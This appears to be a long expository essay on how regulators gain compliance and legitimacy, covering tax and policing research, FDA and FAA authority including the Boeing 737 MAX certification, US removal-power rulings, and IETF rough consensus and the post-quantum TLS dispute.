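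Both trust and power increased the students' intention to pay and reduced their intention to evade. Voluntary compliance was highest when authorities were trusted, and enforced compliance was highest when they were powerful. Trust and power each added less when the other was already high, although the researchers had expected power to work better where trust was high.

The inequality at the start of this section shows why that might happen. If trust alone gives a taxpayer an L of 110 against a cost of 100, the taxpayer will pay even with no chance of an audit, so more audits change nothing. If L is zero, whether the taxpayer pays depends on audits. On this reading, trust and power are partial substitutes, and a tax office with plenty of one gains less from adding the other.

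Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the differences between groups must come from what the students read. But the students, whose average age was 21, were predicting what they would do with imaginary money in an imaginary country. Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2022) answered part of this objection by giving similar scenarios to 2,786 self-employed taxpayers in eleven countries, and again found support for the framework. In *Perceptions of trust and power are associated with tax compliance*, Kogler, Olsen and colleagues compared countries instead of individuals, partly to avoid using the same people's answers to measure both the cause and the effect. Neither study shows how much extra tax a real authority would collect if it became more trusted.

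### Trials at the roadside

The police can run a more realistic experiment, because they deal with thousands of people in nearly identical encounters. In Queensland, Australia, police set up roadblocks and give drivers random breath tests. In *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 60 of these operations into two groups. Officers behaved as usual in one group, and in the other followed a script that expressed neutrality, respect and good motives and gave drivers a chance to speak. Officers gave drivers paper questionnaires to complete.

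Drivers who heard the script were 1.24 times as likely to say that their views on drinking and driving had changed. They also reported more satisfaction with the police, by 0.18 of a standard deviation, and slightly more compliance during the encounter, by 0.07. These differences are small. In a randomly chosen pair of drivers, one from each group, the one who heard the script would report higher compliance about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Few drivers returned the questionnaire, and it could not show whether those who did went on to drink and drive less.

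*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) describes a repeat of the Queensland experiment in Scotland, during a road safety campaign in the winter of 2013–14. The researchers matched police units in pairs and randomly chose one unit from each pair to change its approach. Officers in the chosen units used a checklist of key messages and gave drivers a leaflet. The trial did not reproduce the Queensland result.

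The Scottish trial may have failed because a checklist and a leaflet are a poor substitute for fair treatment. In Queensland, drivers' answers confirmed that they had noticed a difference in how officers treated them. The Queensland effects were also so small that a second trial could easily have missed them. But the theory would be impossible to test if every failure were blamed only on how officers carried out the trial. The Scottish result is at least a warning to regulators who hope to gain acceptance by giving their inspectors better scripts.

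### The dispute over cause and effect

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed this research in an exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017). They accepted that people who think the police treat them fairly usually also see the police as legitimate, and that, with few exceptions, people who see the police as legitimate report obeying the law more. But they argued that no one had shown that police can make people more law-abiding by treating them more fairly.

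Other explanations could produce the same survey results. Children brought up to respect rules may grow into adults who both obey the law and give officials the benefit of the doubt. People who often break the law have more unpleasant encounters with the police, and may see them as unfair as a result. A survey of firms would have the same problem, because a company with a bad safety record gets more visits from inspectors and has more reasons to complain about them.

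Tyler replied that large bodies of research in social psychology and management, some of it experimental, make it likely that fair treatment would work in policing too. He agreed that there was little research on policing itself. Nagin and Telep said they were heartened by this, and that the main remaining disagreement was about what to tell policymakers. Tyler thought the evidence was good enough to begin reforms, while they wanted its weaknesses stated openly. In 2015, a presidential task force had already told American police forces that people are more likely to obey the law when they believe those enforcing it have the right to do so.

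In an update, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) stressed that they were calling for more than additional randomised trials. People form their views of the law over a lifetime, under the influence of family, community and history, so one polite encounter is unlikely to change them much. They also doubted that fairness could do much to prevent violence and theft, which nearly everyone considers wrong whatever they think of the police. They found encouraging new evidence that training changes officers' attitudes, and that community policing with elements of procedural justice improves people's views of the police. They added that fair treatment is worth having for its own sake, even if it has no effect on crime.

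Tyler's causal chain is long, which is another reason to expect small effects. Suppose better treatment raises people's sense of fairness by 0.3 of a standard deviation, each standard deviation of fairness raises perceived legitimacy by 0.4, and each standard deviation of legitimacy raises compliance by 0.3. All three links are real, but the effect of treatment on compliance is only 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3, or less than 0.04 of a standard deviation. A trial would need a very large sample to detect it.

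Researchers have also tested the chain by asking people to read or watch fictional encounters with the police. These experiments establish cause more firmly than surveys do, but only if fairness is the sole difference between the versions. A rude officer may also seem incompetent or seem to be breaking the law. *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice* (Nivette, Nägel and Stan, 2024) reviewed 20 publications to see how far their designs accounted for such complications.

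The sceptics' argument applies only partly to regulators. Few people grow up with strong feelings about the agency that licenses food additives, and a firm may deal with the same inspector for years, so its managers' views of the agency probably depend more on how it treats them. Many regulations also forbid things that few people would think wrong if the law allowed them. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler gives copying software and breaking parking rules as examples of illegal acts that parts of the public don't consider immoral. In these cases conscience gives people little reason to obey, so compliance depends more on whether they see the authority as legitimate.

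Some evidence goes against this argument. A study summarised in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018) looked at compliance with laws on public disturbance, traffic, illegal downloading and distracted driving. For all four, people's moral view of the offence influenced compliance more strongly and consistently than the perceived legitimacy of the authorities. The expected severity of punishment also had a consistent influence, but the expected risk of being caught did not. An agency may therefore achieve more by persuading firms that a rule prevents real harm than by persuading them that the agency has the right to make rules.

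*The Limits of Procedural Justice* points out that if courteous treatment does help the police gain compliance, it needs moral and legal scrutiny like any other tactic. A courteous inspector, for example, could get people to comply with an unjust rule.

### Whether compliance depends on legitimacy

Legitimacy is not necessary for compliance. A firm that feels no obligation to obey a rule will still do so if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of complying, or if complying costs it nothing or earns it money, as following an IETF specification can. Felt obligation is therefore one reason to comply among several, and a regulator can replace it with penalties or an appeal to self-interest.

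Force can have serious drawbacks, however, including some that the simple formula leaves out. A firm can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns. If the factory in the earlier example is worth $1.5 million and inspectors catch one offender in twenty, the largest expected fine is $75,000, less than the filter costs. The agency would have to catch at least one in fifteen to deter the firm. It could threaten to punish the managers personally instead, but mining companies in New South Wales told Gunningham and Sinclair that after the prosecutions began, qualified people started turning down jobs that carried legal responsibility for safety.

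When firms don't trust a regulator, it can make up for their weaker sense of obligation more easily than for the information they stop sharing. A regulator can require firms to report accidents and punish those that don't, but it will struggle to punish a firm for concealing a near miss that only two employees saw. Heavier penalties for the underlying offence may even give those employees more reason to keep quiet. Trust therefore seems most valuable in industries where firms understand the dangers much better than inspectors do, and least valuable where a breach is easy to see from outside.

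The weak causal evidence also matters for how a regulator spends its budget. Even if surveys show that firms trust an agency, nobody has measured the effect of felt obligation on compliance well enough to say how many inspections the agency could safely cut. Treating firms fairly is a much safer policy, because it costs little and is right in any case.

Many trade associations and standards bodies can't fine anyone, and the most they can do to a member is expel it. When the expected penalty is close to zero, a firm will follow their rules only if it thinks it should or if doing so serves its interests.

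## How public agencies gain and lose authority

A public agency can enforce its rules in court, but Black (2021) argues in *Constitutionalising Regulatory Governance Systems* that even state regulators have to create their own legitimacy and trustworthiness to work well. An agency depends on its statute, but also on fair procedures, a reputation for expertise, and some distance from politicians and industry.

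### The statute

Legislators delegate to agencies because they lack the time and knowledge to set safe doses for thousands of drugs. The statute that delegates power also limits it, and an agency that exceeds those limits can lose in court however good its reasons are. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2000 that Congress had never given the agency that power, though the justices accepted that smoking was a grave threat to health. The FDA had the expertise that Raz's theory requires, but it could not regulate cigarettes until Congress passed a new law in 2009.

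A statute can also be too vague. Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to stop "unfair" business practices and left the commission to work out much of what that means. A firm that loses under the commission's interpretation can reasonably ask whether any elected official approved it.

### Procedures

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency that wants to make a rule must normally publish a proposal, let anyone comment, and explain its final decision. People the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down, and judges can check the agency's reasoning without being experts.

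In 1981 the highway safety agency scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It argued that nearly all manufacturers would choose automatic belts that drivers could detach. Two years later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court rejected the decision because the agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead. The agency could change its mind, but it had to give an adequate reason.

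Procedures cover only part of what regulators do. Black points out in *Calling Regulators to Account* that consultations and formal penalties are visible, but most regulation is continuous negotiation between officials and firms, which outsiders can barely see. Procedures also take time, and an agency that tries to protect its rules against every possible lawsuit may finish few of them.

### A reputation for expertise

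In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2010) attributes the FDA's influence largely to what its audiences believe about it. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the drug still had not been approved when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers and required manufacturers to prove that new drugs work.

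Carpenter distinguishes several things an audience may judge, including whether an agency gets results, whether its science is good, whether it protects the vulnerable and whether it follows proper procedure. An agency can rarely impress everyone on all of them. For example, patients may want a drug quickly while scientists want another trial. Carpenter also thinks concern for its reputation makes the FDA cautious, because the public notices the victims of a dangerous drug much more easily than it notices people who died waiting for a good one.

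An agency can lose this kind of authority while keeping its legal powers. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of the eleven outside experts on its advisory panel had voted that the evidence was good enough. Three advisers resigned. Some large hospitals refused to give the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely limited payment to patients in trials. The approval was still valid, but people who would normally have relied on the FDA's judgement assessed the drug themselves.

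### Independence

Suppose a company will spend $1 billion on a water plant if the government promises to let it charge enough to recover the money. Once the plant is running, the company can't move it, and ministers can win votes by forcing prices down. Investors who foresee this won't build the plant. A government can make its promise more believable by giving control of prices to a regulator whom ministers cannot easily dismiss. When an agency decides cases against particular firms, independence has a different purpose, which is to prevent a firm from winning because it is friends with the president.

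An agency's independence fails when ministers find other ways to control it, such as cutting its budget, or when nobody can tell who is responsible. Black observes that ministers play a "double game", delegating decisions but blurring responsibility when it suits them. More than twenty bodies take part in regulating British farming, so each has others to blame when something goes wrong. Independence from ministers also does not by itself make an agency independent of the firms it regulates.

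### Why capture is hard to prove

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He thought this happened because firms have more reason to organise than their customers do. If a rule adds $1 a year to the bills of ten million people and the money is split equally among five firms, each firm gains $2 million a year. The firms will pay for lobbyists, but hardly any customer will write a letter to save a dollar. Politicians supply the rule in return for votes and money.

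Stigler tested this theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, mostly over short distances. Limits tended to be higher in states where rail journeys were long, and where farmers, who wanted to use heavy trucks, owned many trucks. The pattern fits the theory, but it does not show what any railway did to get a limit or what the right limit would have been.

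In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and the historian David Moss (2014) address this gap and define capture as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry tried to cause this shift in a way that could plausibly have worked.

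Few accusations of capture meet this standard. Critics see capture in strict rules, because these can keep out small competitors, and in lax rules, because these save firms money. If both count, almost any policy can serve as evidence. An official who used to work in the industry may favour it, or may be one of the few people who understand it. Regulators sometimes agree with a firm because the firm is right. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry gets its way on some points but the regulation is still worth having. Abolishing the agency makes sense only when capture is strong.

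### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of every new American airliner. It has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so for decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of the work on its behalf. Under a system it adopted in 2005, the FAA authorises a whole unit inside a manufacturer, so Boeing selected and managed the people who represented the FAA at Boeing.

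The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane's large engines changed how it handled, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A false reading from a single sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the software. A Lion Air flight from Jakarta crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

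The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's software activated wrongly, but federal guidelines assumed a response in four. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to. According to Business Jet Traveler, the report also found that one of Boeing's authorised representatives raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but never passed them on to the FAA. A separate panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the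 engineers acting for the FAA.

Many people called this capture. The case easily meets Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, since nobody disputes that the public interest lay in a safe aircraft. The House investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists to suit Boeing, including on how well the MAX protected its rudder cables, which looks like capture. The central failure is harder to classify. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.) Boeing would have had little need to deceive a regulator that did whatever Boeing wanted. Boeing had also lobbied for a law that extended delegation, but Congress passed it in October 2018, long after the FAA had approved the design. The evidence seems to fit an agency that depended on Boeing for information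 better than one that Boeing controlled outright.

Foreign regulators had in turn depended on the FAA. A passenger in Jakarta relied on Indonesia's regulator, which relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing's employees. Countries accept one another's approvals, with varying amounts of their own checking, because few could afford to repeat years of tests on every foreign aircraft.

This reliance broke down within three days of the second crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019. The FAA said the next day that it had found no basis for doing the same, but by then Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union had grounded it too. The United States followed on 13 March, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data. In December 2018, however, the FAA's own analysts had estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its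 lifetime, and the agency had let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. This weakens any claim that the FAA waited for facts while others guessed.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 (Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023) |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
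| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

Europe's regulator announced that it would approve Boeing's changes itself instead of leaving them to the FAA, and would also review other parts of the design. Europe and Canada let pilots cut off a false stall warning that might distract them, but the FAA had not. China's long delay is harder to interpret because the country was in a trade dispute with the United States. DeFazio and Larsen (2020), who chaired the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, urged the FAA to publish the data behind any decision to let the aircraft fly again.

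In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals in Boeing's unit, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information of the kind Boeing had withheld. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped MAX production. It has since returned much of the control it took from Boeing. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing was preparing to build more MAX aircraft each month, and that the FAA said its oversight would not change.

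From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and in July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models again. Alternating weeks make the comparison fair, because the two sets of aircraft should otherwise be similar. But Boeing knew it was on probation, and the FAA's announcement included no figures. The comparison also covered only production, whereas MCAS was a design flaw. As Airways notes, the decision does not let Boeing certify the designs of the two models. The FAA has kept more of the work of certifying designs. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

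### Who controls American agencies now

American courts and presidents have recently weakened both deference to agencies' expertise and agencies' independence from the White House, two of the supports described above. For forty years, under *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether herring boats had to pay for the federal observers they carried. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still consider the agency's view, and Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency. The Court had already ruled in 2022 that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress to use extraordinary powers.

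In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit important rules to the White House for review. He also dismissed dozens of officials whom the law allowed him to remove only for cause, including the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told the two commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse either of misconduct.

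Slaughter sued and lost in the Supreme Court, which ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The ruling concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will too.

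Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that officials who use executive power must be accountable to the president, whom voters choose, so that voters know whom to blame. He added that independent agencies had never been free of politics, because officials whom the president can't control tend to defer to Congress instead. Caruso (2026) goes further in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, saying there was no meaningful check on the agencies' power.

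Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that presidents already had considerable influence. They could choose the FTC's chair, affect its budget and remove commissioners who neglected their duties, and its priorities had shifted from one administration to the next. She thought Congress had balanced accountability against other goods, such as expertise and impartiality. She argued that a president who can dismiss commissioners at will can turn an agency against enemies or use it to do favours for allies. A rule requiring a bipartisan commission also has little effect if the president can fire everyone from the other party. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners left out of five.

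Independence can blur responsibility, as Roberts argues and Black found in Britain. But the 737 MAX case suggests that presidential control is a weak safeguard for technical work. The FAA is part of a department whose head answers to the president, not an independent commission, and Trump himself announced the plane's grounding. Yet voters could hardly have used an election to object to how the agency had checked a piece of flight software. Independence doesn't guarantee good oversight either, so the case for it depends on the task. It seems strongest where an agency judges individual firms or has to keep a promise for longer than a politician stays in office.

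The Court accepted a version of this argument for one agency, the Federal Reserve, in *Trump v. Cook*, which it decided the same day. The case concerned Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court voted five to four to uphold the governors' protection from dismissal without cause and to require notice and a hearing before a dismissal. The majority compared the Federal Reserve to the country's early national banks, and wrote that appearing independent matters to its design as well as being independent. Sotomayor asked why that reasoning should stop at monetary policy. People also have to trust that a nuclear regulator is not doing favours. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*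 (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports critics' fears that the president could use the ruling against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority in *Slaughter* but thought it dangerous to stop there. Congress had given these agencies power to write rules and judge cases as well as enforce the law, and the president now controls all of it. Congress could take some of that power back, but a president would probably veto the attempt, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wants the courts to return lawmaking to Congress and trials to judges and juries. The Congressional Research Service mentions more modest options, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority of them, before a commission can act. Either could restrain a president who wanted to run a commission through one party, but might also leave the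 commission unable to act.

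## How the IETF gets its standards followed

The IETF is a loose organisation of engineers who write protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange web pages, email and calls. It began in 1986 without an act of any legislature, and no president can dismiss the people who run it. It has no members, and anyone can join a working group by subscribing to its email list. Participants officially speak for themselves, even when an employer pays for their time.

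Two boards oversee the work. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) approves standards, and most of its members are area directors, who each supervise the working groups in a field such as security. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) gives long-range advice and hears appeals. A nominating committee chooses nearly all members of both boards, and the IETF draws that committee's voting members by lot from experienced volunteers.

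### From a draft to a standard

Suppose an engineer at a small firm invents a better way for phones to set their clocks. She can post her proposal as an Internet-Draft without anyone's permission. The draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless she updates it. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), the IETF's basic rulebook for the past thirty years, says vendors should never claim that a product complies with a draft.

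If the chairs of a working group find enough support, the group adopts the draft and takes over the text. Participants then revise it by email and at meetings, often for years. When the chairs think it is ready, they issue a working group last call, which invites any remaining objections. If they find consensus, the document goes to the area director and then to the IESG, which holds another last call, lasting at least two weeks, in which anyone may comment. The IESG then decides whether to approve the document.

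Approved documents become numbered RFCs, short for "Request for Comments". Many RFCs are not standards. An Informational RFC, for example, records something useful without recommending it.

People who think a working group ignored their views or made a serious technical mistake have two months to begin an appeal. They must go first to the group's chairs, then to the area director, the IESG and finally the IAB. The IAB can annul an IESG decision, but it can't itself approve a standard. Anyone who thinks the procedures themselves are unfair can appeal to the trustees of the Internet Society, the non-profit organisation that supports the IETF.

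The IETF's appeals process is a little like the court review that American agencies face, but the reviewers are insiders. People who serve on the IESG and the IAB have usually worked alongside the chairs whose decisions they review. They understand the technical issues better than a court would, but a complainant who already distrusts the chairs has little reason to trust the reviewers.

### Rough consensus

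In 1992 the computer scientist David Clark summed up how the IETF makes decisions: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest explanation of rough consensus. The IETF can't hold a proper vote because it has no membership to determine who may vote. Requiring unanimity would let one stubborn person block a decision. Under rough consensus, a group must address every objection, but it can go ahead even if some of the people who objected remain unsatisfied.

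A group can address an objection by changing the draft, or by examining the problem and deciding it is worth living with. Resnick advises chairs to ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" instead of asking whether everyone likes it, which helps separate real defects from matters of taste.

At meetings, chairs sometimes ask each side to hum. A hum shows roughly how much support each side has but is hard to mistake for a vote. If one option gets a much louder hum, the chair can invite its opponents to explain what is wrong with it. Resnick complains that some chairs simply declare the louder side the winner.

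One of Resnick's examples shows how far rough consensus is from majority rule. About a hundred people support a new protocol, and five object that it will clog the network because it has no way to slow down when traffic is heavy. Nobody answers them. At last call, a hundred people write that the document is ready, but the group still doesn't have rough consensus because it has ignored the objection. It could have gone ahead despite the five objections if it had seriously considered congestion and found good reasons to accept the risk.

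In the other example, a group has six active experts. One of them wants to replace a well-tested algorithm with an elegant new one that runs especially well on their own hardware. The other five reply that the existing algorithm works well enough, even on that hardware, and that a new one is riskier. The sixth expert then gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part before, to write in favour of the new algorithm. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Five people now support keeping the existing algorithm and about a hundred oppose it, but the chair may still declare rough consensus for keeping it. If one of the recruits had pointed out a security hole, the group would have had to deal with it.

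Judging consensus by whether objections have been answered protects a minority with a good argument and makes packing a meeting pointless. It also gives the chair a great deal of power, because the chair has to judge whether the group has answered an objection or merely repeated itself. Resnick admits that chairs can get this wrong, and thinks they owe objectors a reasoned explanation, which is roughly what American courts demand of agencies.

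Not all IETF participants agree with Resnick about numbers. Under earlier guidelines, the group's "dominant view" was to prevail, and 51 per cent support was too little for rough consensus while 99 per cent was more than enough. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that Resnick was changing IETF practice while claiming to clarify it. Resnick acknowledged the difference from the older text and published the document as an Informational RFC, so it doesn't bind any chair.

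### Running code

"Running code" means that working software counts for more than a design on paper. Under Bradner's rules, a specification could reach the second of three levels only after at least two teams had independently built versions that worked together. The group had to remove any feature that had not passed this test. The requirement exposes ambiguity, because two programmers who read a sentence differently will probably build products that fail to communicate.

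However, the rules usually require no working software at the entry level, called Proposed Standard, and most specifications never move beyond it. For most standards, then, running code is customary but not required for approval. The IETF merged the two upper levels in 2011, and in July 2026 its *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* group was close to finishing a replacement for Bradner's whole document.

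A standard faces a harder test after publication, when manufacturers decide whether to use it. If many of them spend money implementing it, that is evidence that competent people find it useful. Working groups are also more disciplined because their participants don't want to waste three years on a standard nobody will use.

Adoption is an imperfect test because the value of a standard depends on how many others use it. Suppose a feature costs a manufacturer $4 per device and is worth $10 if every other device has it, or a proportionate amount if only some do. If *s* is the share of other devices with the feature, the manufacturer gains by adding it when

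10 × *s* > 4

or when *s* is above 40 per cent. An excellent standard can therefore stall because nobody wants to go first, while a mediocre one can survive because everyone already has it. The IETF first specified IPv6, which provides far more internet addresses than the older system, in 1995. Roughly thirty years later, only about half of Google's users connected with it. Engineers mostly agreed that the internet needed more addresses, but any one network gained little by switching early.

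### A private regulator with public effects

Nottingham, an engineer who has chaired several IETF groups, describes the IETF as a transnational private regulator. It works across borders without a mandate from any state, and it influences people's behavior by helping to decide what their software can do.

In 2018 the IETF published a way to encrypt the requests that browsers make to find a website's address. British internet providers objected, because many of them read those requests to block illegal sites. They risked losing this means of filtering once browser makers adopted the standard, even though they had not adopted it themselves. Voluntary adoption is good evidence that the adopters accept a standard, but it doesn't settle whether the IETF is entitled to set standards that burden everyone else.

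In a more ambitious defence, *Habermas@Discourse.net*, the legal scholar Michael Froomkin (2003) argued that the IETF is a rare example of a real rule-maker that meets the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's demanding conditions for legitimacy. Habermas holds that rules are legitimate if the people they affect could agree to them in a fair discussion. Everyone affected must be able to take part and question any claim, nobody may coerce anyone else, and participants must try to persuade each other with reasons. The IETF's email lists are open, its archives are public, and its participants continually debate and justify their own procedures.

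Resnick's account supports Froomkin on the last condition. Resnick rejects "horse-trading", in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal, because it leaves two unsolved problems in the standard. But the condition that everyone affected can take part is much harder to meet, because internet standards affect billions of people who have never heard of the IETF.

The IAB tried to answer this difficulty in *The Internet is for End Users* (2020), which Nottingham wrote for the board. It argued that the IETF should favour end users, the people who ultimately depend on a technology, when their interests conflict with those of other parties. For a protocol that controls routers, the end users are the people whose data passes through the routers, not the technicians who manage them. The board warned that the IETF would deserve to lose users' trust if it put vendors first. It also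 accepted that engineers have no special insight into what is good for users and should seek out the groups their work affects.

The IETF has taken an explicit position on at least one political controversy. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), which it published after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American and British surveillance, tells designers to treat mass surveillance as a technical attack and to make it harder where they can, regardless of who does it or why. An elected government could fairly reply that voters should decide how much surveillance to allow. The IETF's best answer is probably the practical one that a protocol one government can easily tap is usually open to other governments and to criminals.

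### Who takes part

McQuistin and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, analysed 2.4 million emails and 8,711 RFCs. They found that North America's share of RFC authors fell from roughly three-quarters in 2001 to under half in 2020, mostly because the shares of Europe and Asia grew. Standards were also taking much longer to produce, which favours people whose employers will pay them to keep working on one. Many authors work for large technology companies such as Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Google, and women are a small minority of participants.

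Money and language also keep people out. The IETF works in English and holds three week-long meetings a year, on different continents. A volunteer who spends $3,000 on each trip needs $9,000 and three weeks off work a year. The anthropologist Corinne Cath, who studied human rights advocates at the IETF, argued in *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023) that openness isn't enough, because an abrasive culture drives away people who are formally allowed to take part.

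Defenders can point out that people can take part remotely, that the IETF waives the remote fee for those who can't afford it, and that groups are supposed to settle decisions on the email list. Technical knowledge is also a more reasonable entry requirement than money, since someone who doesn't understand congestion can't judge whether a protocol will cause it. And rough consensus limits the advantage of a company that sends fifty employees, because an unanswered objection from one student should outweigh all of them.

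These replies work best for technical faults that anyone with the right skills could find. They are weaker on whose interests a standard should serve. A student's engineering skill may let her show that a protocol leaks data, but it doesn't entitle her to speak for hospital patients in Kenya. The IAB's advice to consult affected groups would help, but the IETF can't make its working groups follow it.

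### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

TLS is the protocol that encrypts a browser's connection to a bank or a webmail service. The two computers begin by agreeing on a secret key, traditionally by a method based on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break that method, and eavesdroppers can record traffic now to decrypt later. ML-KEM, a newer method that the US standards agency NIST published in 2024, is designed to resist quantum computers, but cryptographers have had less time to look for its weaknesses.

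A *hybrid* key exchange uses both methods, so an attacker has to break both. A *pure* exchange relies on ML-KEM alone. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds a suitable quantum computer while a message is still sensitive, and a 4 per cent chance that someone finds a serious flaw in ML-KEM in that time. If the two events are independent, a pure exchange has a 4 per cent chance of exposing the message, and a hybrid exchange has a 2 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.04). The hybrid's advantage shrinks as the chance of a suitable quantum computer rises.

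The TLS working group produced a hybrid standard with relatively little trouble, although the IESG noted a controversy over which versions to recommend. Browsers were using the hybrid before it became an RFC. Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026) cites figures from Cloudflare, a company that sits between browsers and many websites. Hybrid ML-KEM protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, but only about 15 per cent of the website servers behind it use the method, probably because a few companies update most browsers automatically, while thousands of separate owners look after the servers.

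The pure version has caused a fight lasting more than a year. Its leading opponent is Daniel Bernstein, a prominent cryptographer.

| Date | What happened to the pure ML-KEM draft |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Two chairs find rough consensus to adopt it. The third chair, who wrote it, stands aside |
| June 2025 | An area director declines to process Bernstein's complaint |
| August–October 2025 | Bernstein appeals twice to the IESG |
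| December 2025 | After a first working group last call, the chairs have found no consensus to publish |
| February 2026 | The chairs issue a second last call |
| 19 July 2026 | After a third last call, the chairs declare rough consensus |
| 30 July 2026 | The IESG opens a last call for the whole IETF, with comments due by 13 August |
| September 2026 | The document is still a draft |

Bernstein argues that dropping the elliptic-curve layer is a needless risk, because keeping it adds almost no overhead. He also suspects the motives of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which wants the pure version and has a history of sabotaging cryptographic standards. Supporters reply that the document doesn't recommend anything. Dukhovni (2026) argues in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that publication would only give people who choose pure ML-KEM a stable description of how to use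 it. The document is Informational, and a public registry will mark the method "N", meaning that the IETF takes no position on its suitability. Other standards bodies have asked for a stable reference to cite.

Salz (2025) pointed out in *NSA up to their old tricks* that the pure draft had seen "zero uptake" while the hybrid was in wide use. But iang, replying in the same discussion, feared that publishing even an unpopular option could do harm, because the NSA could use an IETF document to persuade less knowledgeable buyers. The cryptographer Tanja Lange similarly objected that readers will take any RFC as an endorsement. The supporters' biggest difficulty is that many buyers can't assess cryptography themselves and rely on the IETF's name, so the more people trust the IETF, the less neutral it is to publish something with no recommendation.

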